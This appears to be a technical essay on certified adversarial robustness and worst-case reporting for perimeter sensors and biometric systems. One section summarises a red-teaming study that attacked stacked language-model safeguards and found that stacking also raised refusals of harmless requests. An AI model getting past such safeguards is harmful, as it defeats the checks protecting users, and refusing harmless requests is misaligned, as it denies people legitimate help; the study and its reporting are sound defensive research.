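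Exact methods track the connection between u and v, but they need far more computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had shown exact methods to work on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

Object detectors are still hard to certify. They produce a varying number of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, and then delete boxes that overlap too much. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for such detectors as "still at an early stage" and formal verification as not yet applicable to large ones. It cites a certified runway detector from 2025 that works on cropped images of 128 by 128 pixels. One problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a cut-down version of the well-known detector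 YOLOv2 on images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

Competitors in that problem had to prove that, after any change within the stated limits, at least one box would still report the same object with enough confidence. That property would suit a perimeter alarm, which only needs to report that someone is there. A driverless car may need a pedestrian's exact position.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on every copy and takes a majority vote. The defender draws the noise at random, as with the inspector's lot. An adversary may know the detector and the amount of noise, but cannot choose a picture to suit noise that the system has not yet drawn.

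Let s again be the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, and let p be the probability that the detector reports a person in a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is above one-half, the majority will still report a person after any change to the picture smaller than

R = s Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution and R is called the certified radius. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. The formula is the same as for the distance to a flat boundary in noise, but here it limits how soon the vote can change, whatever the boundary's shape.

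To prove this, Cohen and colleagues ask how far p could fall if an adversary changed the picture by a distance t. The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all detectors that report a person in a share p of the original copies, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its share of votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/s)

and no other detector can fall further.

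| Size of the change, t | Lowest possible share reporting a person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |

The proof requires no assumptions about the detector. For a perimeter, the object detector's output on each noisy copy could count as one vote, "person" or "no person", and the theorem would apply without any analysis of bounding boxes.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. If all n copies produce the same answer, the formula for a perfect test record gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9 per cent confidence. The certified radius is then 3.2s for 10,000 copies. Using ten times as many copies increases it to 3.8s, a gain of less than a fifth.

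Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph with 100,000 copies on a single graphics card. Voting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. In that mode the system declines to answer when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary may be able to force a refusal. A site could count every refusal as an alarm so that an intruder gains nothing by forcing one, but this would add nuisance alarms. The system declined to answer on 12 per cent of ordinary photographs with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000.

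### The cost in ordinary accuracy

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Recent systems reduce this difficulty by using an image-generating model to remove noise from each copy before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each figure below is the percentage of photographs that the vote both labels correctly and certifies to the stated radius.

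| Noise, s | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every picture | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 for every picture | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen for each picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method, in which a separate network chooses the noise level for each picture. The certificate also has to cover that choice. The top row has a zero because Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which limits the radius to about 3.2s, or 1.6 when s is 0.5.

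In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of ImageNet photographs to a radius of 1.0, with an ordinary accuracy of 57 per cent. The best figures in the table at that radius are 52.4 per cent certified and 74.4 per cent ordinary accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives an accuracy of 88.6 per cent for the same type of classifier without noise. Certification therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about 14 points with s = 0.5 and about 33 points with s = 1.0. A perimeter detector might lose less accuracy, because deciding whether a picture contains a person is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories.

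*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy than the usual method. Its method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near each picture. A site that needed a strict guarantee would also need a limit on that approximation's error.

Another approach builds the limit into the network. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by a distance t cannot change the output by more than L × t. If an alarm score is 0.6 above its threshold and L is 1, no input change smaller than 0.6 can prevent the alarm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, explains that they provide a certificate from a single run, so they need the least computation of any certified models to use.

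Lébé and colleagues built object detectors with most of their layers constrained in this way. They attacked the detectors with several search programs rather than certifying them. The table gives the average precision of one conventional detector and its constrained version, with and without an attack designed to make objects vanish.

| Pictures | Detector | No attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
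| Road scenes | Conventional | 78.7 | 57.5 |
| Road scenes | Constrained | 74.7 | 74.0 |
| Runways | Conventional | 96.5 | 5.2 |
| Runways | Constrained | 88.8 | 82.4 |

The constraint lowered performance by 4 points on ordinary road scenes and nearly 8 on runways, but the constrained detectors lost very little under an attack that nearly disabled the conventional runway detector. Stronger attacks may cause larger losses, since these figures come from searching for attacks, not from proofs.

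### Changes confined to part of a picture

Certificates for localised changes come closer to what a person can do in front of a camera. They cover attacks that change some pixels completely, as a printed pattern might, as long as the changed area stays within a size limit.

One way to obtain such a certificate is to blank out one region of the picture at a time, run the detector on each masked copy, and raise an alarm if it finds a person in any of them. The regions must be large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one always covers the altered area completely. The copy with that region blanked out is the same as it would have been without the attack. So if the detector finds the person in every masked copy of the original picture, no alteration of the permitted size can prevent the alarm.

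ObjectSeeker, an object detection system, uses masks to defend against patterns meant to hide objects. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raised certified performance by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods, while lowering performance on ordinary pictures by about 1 per cent. Smoothing lowers performance on ordinary pictures much more, though the two methods certify against different changes.

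Newer methods use masks to certify more kinds of picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees a warning for every harmful altered version of a certified picture. The method may not recover the correct label, but a warning would be enough for a perimeter. It certifies many pictures that earlier methods of this type could not, because the model mislabelled them or labelled them differently under different masks. *CertMask* (2025) works on how best to arrange the masks. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify pictures that an attacker has already altered, which matters because a site in operation has no unaltered picture of a real intruder.

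### How much a certificate covers at a perimeter

A smoothing certificate covers only changes that are tiny compared with a change of clothes. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 allows one number in a picture to change from black to white, or 1,000 numbers to change by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel picture change equally, each can change by less than one step.

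Now suppose an intruder's clothes fill 1,000 pixels of that picture, or 3,000 numbers, and a different outfit changes each by 50 steps. The distance is

(50/255) × √3,000 = 10.7

which is more than nine times the certified radius of 1.16. Even with 100,000 unanimous copies, certifying that distance would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, where 1.0 is the entire range from black to white. A person who fills 2 per cent of the picture would probably be impossible to recognise through so much noise.

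A certificate also covers only pictures close to one starting picture. If the same person takes a step to the left, many pixels change, and the new picture lies far outside the certificate. The site could certify 1,000 test pictures and report the share that passed, but that share would again be an average over the people, places and postures the site chose.

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. It describes smoothing certificates as guarantees against additive changes, which add numbers to the pixel values. An adversary who could tamper slightly with the video between camera and detector would make such changes. But a site can authenticate its video to detect tampering of any size, which protects against that adversary more thoroughly than a certificate does.

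Localised certificates are more useful because they cover an intruder carrying a patterned object, whatever the pattern, if the object's image is small enough and the object does not alter the rest of the scene. The certificate fails when the pattern covers most of the body, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern also hides the person. Distance does not help, since the pattern and the person shrink together in the image.

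Researchers can also certify a system against changes described in physical terms. *COMMIT* (2024) does this for systems that combine several sensors by dividing the range of a change into small intervals, testing a point in each, and proving that the result holds across the interval. This may take only a few hundred tests for a single variable, such as the angle of an object, but six variables with ten intervals each give a million combinations. An assessor could certify a range of distances and angles for one person in one outfit this way, but would still have to decide how to describe, in a few numbers, every outfit and posture an intruder could choose.

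## What should a vulnerability assessment report and calculate with?

For one sensor, a site may have an average from random trials, results for particular strategies, a red team's findings and perhaps a certificate. In a vulnerability assessment, analysts have to turn this evidence into a probability that the guards will stop an attack. They usually start by entering a single detection probability for each sensor.

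### The weakest route through a site

The assessment uses path analysis to look for the adversary's best route. An analyst lists the places where an intruder could cross each layer of the site and assigns each place a detection probability and a delay. A program then ranks the routes by probability of interruption, and the route with the lowest probability is the weakest.

Only alarms before the critical detection point count, and analysts find that point by working backwards from the end of the theft. In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training module *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, the guards need 100 seconds to respond and a thief's last four tasks take 60, 10, 30 and 10 seconds. An alarm at the start of the 60-second task leaves 110 seconds, which is just enough, but an alarm at the end of it leaves only 50.

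If a route has k sensors before the critical detection point, and they respond independently, the chance of an alarm in time is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

The following site is invented. Its guards need 140 seconds, and we can assume that they always receive an alarm and respond as planned.

| Route | Sensor | Time left at the sensor | Average detection probability | Lowest detection probability |
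|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Fence | 220 s | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| North | Outer door | 160 s | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| North | Inner door | 50 s | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| South | Fence | 180 s | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| South | Inner door | 50 s | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An alarm at the inner doors comes too late to matter. Calculated with the averages, the chance of a timely alarm is 0.96 in the north and 0.97 in the south, so the analyst reports 0.96 and recommends strengthening the north. For an intruder who knows the sensors, the chance is 0.925 in the north and 0.40 in the south. The analysis has overstated the site's protection and recommended strengthening the wrong route.

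Path analysis of this kind assumes that the intruder takes the route where detection is least likely, and then crosses each sensor using the same mix of methods as the testers. The resulting probability is never below the true worst case, but it can be far above it if some methods are much harder to detect than others.

Analysts know that detection depends on what the intruder does. Some path-analysis programs let the user select the intruder's tools, and Byrum and colleagues write that force, stealth and deceit at the same entrance would each have a different detection probability. But their sample tables give only one detection figure per sensor, such as 0.70 for a microwave sensor. The NRC's rule of testing the approach that is hardest to detect brings such a figure closer to the lowest detection probability for that sensor, provided the testers have identified that approach correctly.

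An assessment may also average test results across years. Byrum and colleagues suggest giving this year's performance tests more weight than last year's, for example 60 and 40 per cent, to establish trends. If a sensor's detection probability has dropped from 0.95 to 0.70, these weights give 0.80, but anyone who attacks this year faces a detection probability of 0.70.

Byrum and colleagues say that averaging system effectiveness over different attack scenarios is "not an appropriate method", because adversaries can choose the scenario that suits them best. The same argument applies to averaging a sensor's detection probability over different ways of crossing it, because adversaries can choose how they cross.

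### Two sensors and one strategy

Sites often cover the same ground with two sensors so that one can catch what the other misses. The earlier sensor with four strategies has an average detection probability of 0.974. If a site installs two copies of it, multiplying their average miss rates gives 0.0257 × 0.0257, or 0.00066, so the pair seems to detect 0.999 of intrusions.

An intruder who uses strategy 4 faces a detection probability of 0.20 at each sensor. If their misses are independent given that strategy, the pair detects

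1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.36

Even if the two sensors respond independently to each crossing by strategy 4, they can be weak together, because the intruder has chosen a strategy that is hard for both to detect. If they also tend to miss the same crossings, perhaps because of rain, their combined detection probability could fall as low as 0.20.

The 0.999 is wrong even for the testers' own mixture of strategies. Averaging the pair's detection probability over that mixture gives 0.993, so both sensors miss about ten times as often as the multiplication predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the sensors' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss at a rate of

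m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

Even the modest correlation in the example (ρ = 0.24) matters, because the product of two low miss rates is tiny and the correlation adds a lot to it.

A second sensor with a different weakness would be much more valuable. Suppose it has the same four detection probabilities, but with the values for strategies 3 and 4 exchanged. The pair would detect each of those strategies with probability 0.976, and the other two even more often. The pair's lowest detection probability would therefore rise from 0.36 to 0.976. An engineer who compared only the sensors' lowest values would see no difference between the two purchases.

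The analyst therefore needs each sensor's result for the same strategy and must combine those results before looking for the minimum. A model that represents a whole detection zone as one line with one overall probability cannot provide the separate results, and Byrum and colleagues warn that it hides the individual sensors' vulnerabilities.

### What to measure in a layered system

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards stacked around a language model, including filters on the user's request and a separate model that judges whether the request is harmful. They distinguish three easily confused quantities, each with an equivalent at a perimeter.

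| Quantity | For language-model safeguards | For two sensors at a perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vulnerability | Can an attacker obtain the same harmful answer past each safeguard, with an attack tailored to each? | Can a red team get past each sensor, using a different strategy for each? |
| Joint failure | Do two safeguards fail on the same input? | Do both sensors miss the same crossing? |
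| Performance when assembled | How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed? | How often does a red team cross the whole system without an alarm? |

An adversary who can defeat each of two sensors separately may not be able to defeat both at once, because each strategy might defeat one sensor and set off the other. To measure joint failure, a site has to run both sensors during the same crossings and record each sensor's output for each strategy. It also has to let a red team attack the two sensors together if it wants to test the assembled system.

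In their main experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of the safeguards together, leaving out the strongest. The attacks succeeded for 57 per cent of harmful requests. They had predicted 47 per cent from the requests on which separate attacks had beaten all six. The best of the six alone let through 65 per cent.

They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the searches may explain part of it. Their attack program succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no safeguard, and the results of two such runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only about 67 per cent of requests. The predicted success rate would therefore fall from 74 to about 67 per cent even if the two safeguards did nothing. Whatever the cause, the prediction from separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

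Agreement between safeguards can also mislead. Two of the seven blocked none of the 800 inputs they shared, so their results were perfectly correlated. A site that measures whether its sensors miss together should also record how often each one detects anything.

Stacking the safeguards also led to more refusals for ordinary users. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused in at least one test, but the assembled stack refused 83. Nuisance alarms from a combined detection system may also need to be measured on the whole system, especially if one component changes the data that another receives.

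In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strongest safeguard let through 3 per cent of attacks from one search program and 19 per cent from another that had about a thirtieth of the search budget. They conclude that a safeguard's measured strength depends on the combination of stack, adversary and target. They tested two older, fairly small language models, so the percentages do not transfer to sensors.

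### How biometric testers report attacks

Manufacturers of fingerprint and face-recognition systems have faced the same reporting problem. A presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with such a system by presenting an artificial object or an altered body feature to it. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (second edition, January 2023), the international standard for testing defences against these attacks, requires testers to rate each "species" of attack separately, where a species is a set of attack objects made by the same method.

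The standard explains the reason with two imaginary systems that face ten species of attack, each presented a hundred times. The first detects every attack of nine species and none of the tenth, so its overall detection rate is 90 per cent. The second detects 85 per cent of the attacks of each species. The first system has the higher average but is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can succeed every time. It would be the better system if something prevented attackers from using that species.

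The standard's basic error rate is the share of attacks of one species that the system accepts as genuine. Another measure is the highest such rate among species within a given "attack potential", which combines the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. It corresponds to a worst-case detection probability over a stated set of strategies.

The standard limits what can be concluded from such rates. Testers can easily define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint from current materials, but results for those would not carry over to the next new material. A different tester might also have a higher or lower success rate with the same species. Under the standard, security evaluators can reasonably assume the best possible attack quality, which gives a guaranteed minimum detection rate "for the specific test set".

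Certification adds a threshold. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric components for passwordless login. According to the revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a January 2018 draft required attack success rates below 20 per cent for most species and below 50 per cent for all of them, so a product could have passed even if one species worked almost half the time. The limit fell to 7 per cent in 2020, and in 2021 the alliance introduced separate limits of 15 and 7 per cent for two levels of certification.

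Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint product met the 7 per cent limit, with a success rate below 1 per cent in 2,100 attempts. Suppose a test of that size used fourteen species 150 times each, and twenty attempts succeeded, all with the same species. The overall success rate would be below 1 per cent, but the rate for that species would be 13 per cent. FIDO's definition avoids this problem by calculating the rate for each species.

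A threshold on observed results is also weaker than a statistical claim. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), its Level 2 test allowed an attack success rate of 1 per cent, with five species and 750 presentations. If a product stopped all 150 presentations of each species, the 95 per cent upper bound on each species' success rate would still be 2 per cent, so passing would not prove that every species succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

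Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, extend the maximum from a list of species to every possible input. Biometric systems compare an input with a template, the stored record of an enrolled person. The usual false accept rate averages over people's inputs and over templates, so it describes someone who presents their own finger and hopes to match another person's template. A "wolf" is an input that matches the templates of many people. Une and colleagues define

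wolf attack probability = max over inputs of the average over templates of P(match)

The attacker in this definition knows the matching algorithm but nothing about the victim's fingerprint. The formula therefore takes the worst case over the input, which the attacker chooses, and averages over the template, which the attacker doesn't know. The worst-case detection probability follows the same rule, and path analysis could too.

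The difference can be very large. For one fingerprint-matching algorithm, earlier researchers had estimated a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance that a random guess would match. Une and colleagues calculated a wolf attack probability of 2⁻²¹, or about one in two million. For a published method of matching finger veins, they proved that one input matches every template, so the probability is 1. The proof covers only the matching step. They had not found such an input for the complete system, which must also extract the vein pattern from an image.

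The maximum is easier to calculate for a short matching formula than for a camera model with millions of parameters. For such a model, testers can usually find only the lowest detection probability among the strategies they have tried.

### A claim about the lowest value

Even a finite list of strategies needs careful statistics. Suppose a site wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a sensor has at least a 0.90 probability of detecting each of seven listed strategies. Testers make 29 crossings with each strategy, 203 in all, and the sensor passes only if it detects every crossing.

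If the claim is false, at least one strategy has a detection probability below 0.90. The chance that this strategy produces 29 alarms in 29 crossings is less than

0.90²⁹ = 0.047

The sensor can't pass unless that strategy does, so the chance of a wrongful pass is also below 5 per cent. With 28 crossings, the figure would be 5.2 per cent, which is slightly too high.

Statisticians often require stricter tests for multiple comparisons, because each one adds a chance of a lucky result. The seven tests here need no such correction, because the sensor must pass all of them. They would need one if the site could make its claim only for the strategies that passed. If the detection probability were just below 0.90 for all seven strategies, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be about 29 per cent.

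The same 203 alarms give a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.985 on the average detection probability for an equal mixture of the seven strategies. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 0.985 as the bound on the average, although the evidence supports only 0.90 for the lowest of the seven.

A rule that allows no misses will also reject many good sensors. Testers can avoid this by making more crossings and allowing a few misses, as long as they set the plan before they start.

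| Crossings per strategy | Misses allowed per strategy | Total crossings | Chance of passing if every detection probability is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 203 | 13% |
| 46 | 1 | 322 | 57% |
| 61 | 2 | 427 | 85% |

All three plans support the same claim, which covers only the seven listed strategies. The results will look the same even if the sensor detects some unlisted strategy only one time in ten.

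### A report with five entries

A report on a sensor could have five entries, because no single figure can describe the average, the listed strategies and the search for unlisted ones. The table gives example entries for an invented camera that recognises people, tested in one segment with one version of its software.

| Entry | Result for the invented camera |
|---|---|
| Average detection probability, with its test distribution | 0.993, from 298 alarms in 300 random crossings; 95% lower bound 0.979. Half the crossings were walks, a quarter runs and a quarter crawls, spread over a year of days and nights. |
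| Result for each listed strategy | Seven strategies, A to G, with 46 crossings each. The camera detected every crossing for five strategies and missed one crossing for each of the other two. All seven are at least 0.90 at 95% confidence. |
| Lowest result, with the strategy set | 0.30 for strategy H, from 6 alarms in 20 fresh crossings. The set covers one adult on foot in any weather, with ordinary clothing and objects and no tampering with equipment. |
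| Red team's knowledge, effort and outcome | Three people had the design documents and a copy of the detector that showed its confidence scores. They found H after 90 hours and no other repeatable strategy in 70 more. |
| Certificate and its scope | For 640 of 1,000 stored pictures, no alteration confined to 2% of the picture can prevent an alarm. The certificate does not cover changes of clothing, posture or position. |

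The average still predicts the results of routine tests, and a fall in it would show that the camera is deteriorating.

For an informed adversary, the analyst should calculate each scenario with the detection probability for the strategy used in it, such as 0.30 for strategy H, and report the lowest system effectiveness among the scenarios. Because the 0.30 comes from only twenty crossings, a cautious analyst would also repeat the calculation with its 95 per cent lower bound of 0.14.

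The analyst can add a second sensor in the same way. If a microwave link detects strategy H with probability 0.92, and its misses against H are independent of the camera's, the pair detects H with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.944. The pair may now be weakest against a different strategy, so the analyst has to recalculate all eight.

If the red team had found nothing, the report would have no figure for strategy H, but an unknown weakness might still exist. The analyst could then ask how bad it would have to be to matter. Byrum and colleagues describe "key protection elements", whose failure alone would reduce a site's effectiveness to an unacceptable level. Suppose the site requires a system effectiveness of 0.80, the guards win 90 per cent of the fights they reach in time, and the other sensors before the critical detection point raise an alarm with a probability of 0.85. The site meets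 its requirement if

0.90 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − p)] ≥ 0.80

which means that the camera's detection probability, p, must be at least 0.26. If the site could not tolerate a fall to 0.80, it would depend heavily on a search that found nothing. Here it can tolerate a serious weakness in the camera, though not a complete failure, as long as the other sensors still work against the same strategy.

### Is one number better?

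Regulators and buyers have good reason to want a single number, because it lets them set a minimum, compare products and check compliance without studying every test in detail. Byrum and colleagues themselves recommend a benchmark for system effectiveness, which helps a site decide whether it needs new equipment.

They also want every scenario to meet that benchmark, not just the average across scenarios. A regulator could do the same for sensors by requiring a detection probability of at least 0.90 for every strategy on a common list. This would still give the regulator one threshold and a simple pass or fail. FIDO's rules already combine a single limit with separate rates for each species.

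Comparing products by their lowest result is harder. A manufacturer that hires a better red team will probably report a lower figure than a rival that barely searched for weaknesses, and a short list of strategies makes any sensor look better. For a fair comparison, the regulator would have to choose the list and have the same independent team spend the same effort on each product. The ISO/IEC standard warns that even similar tests of biometric systems are not necessarily comparable, so a small difference between two products should carry little weight. Manufacturers may also design only for the strategies on a fixed list, which is another reason to keep the red team's search separate from the listed tests.

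Five entries can also give a false impression of precision. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns that calculated results can "falsely imply greater accuracy than available data supports". Its method also has a version with five grades, from very low to very high, each covering a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. On that scale, the invented camera's detection probability is very high on average and low against strategy H. A site with too few tests to justify decimals could report a grade for each strategy instead, and the difference would still be obvious.

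A more serious objection is secrecy, because an intruder who read a full report on the invented camera would learn to use strategy H and save 90 hours of searching. The biometric standard partly addresses this. Its reporting rules, which appear in English in the Czech standards database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), require a full description of the system under test, the attack types and the information available to the evaluator. But they allow testers to remove or generalise sensitive details in summaries for wider release.

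A site could likewise describe its strategies only in a restricted report and identify them by letter in the published results, as in the table. Outsiders would then know that one strategy had beaten the camera repeatedly and how long the search had taken, but not how to carry out that strategy. An intruder could still infer from the published 0.30 that a search was worthwhile, so a site might withhold that figure too until it had repaired the weakness.

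Keeping the result from the public does not justify leaving it out of the vulnerability assessment, because the analysts already handle plans of the site, guard positions and the design basis threat. If their version of the report contains only the 0.993, they will calculate the site's defences as if the intruder crossed at random.
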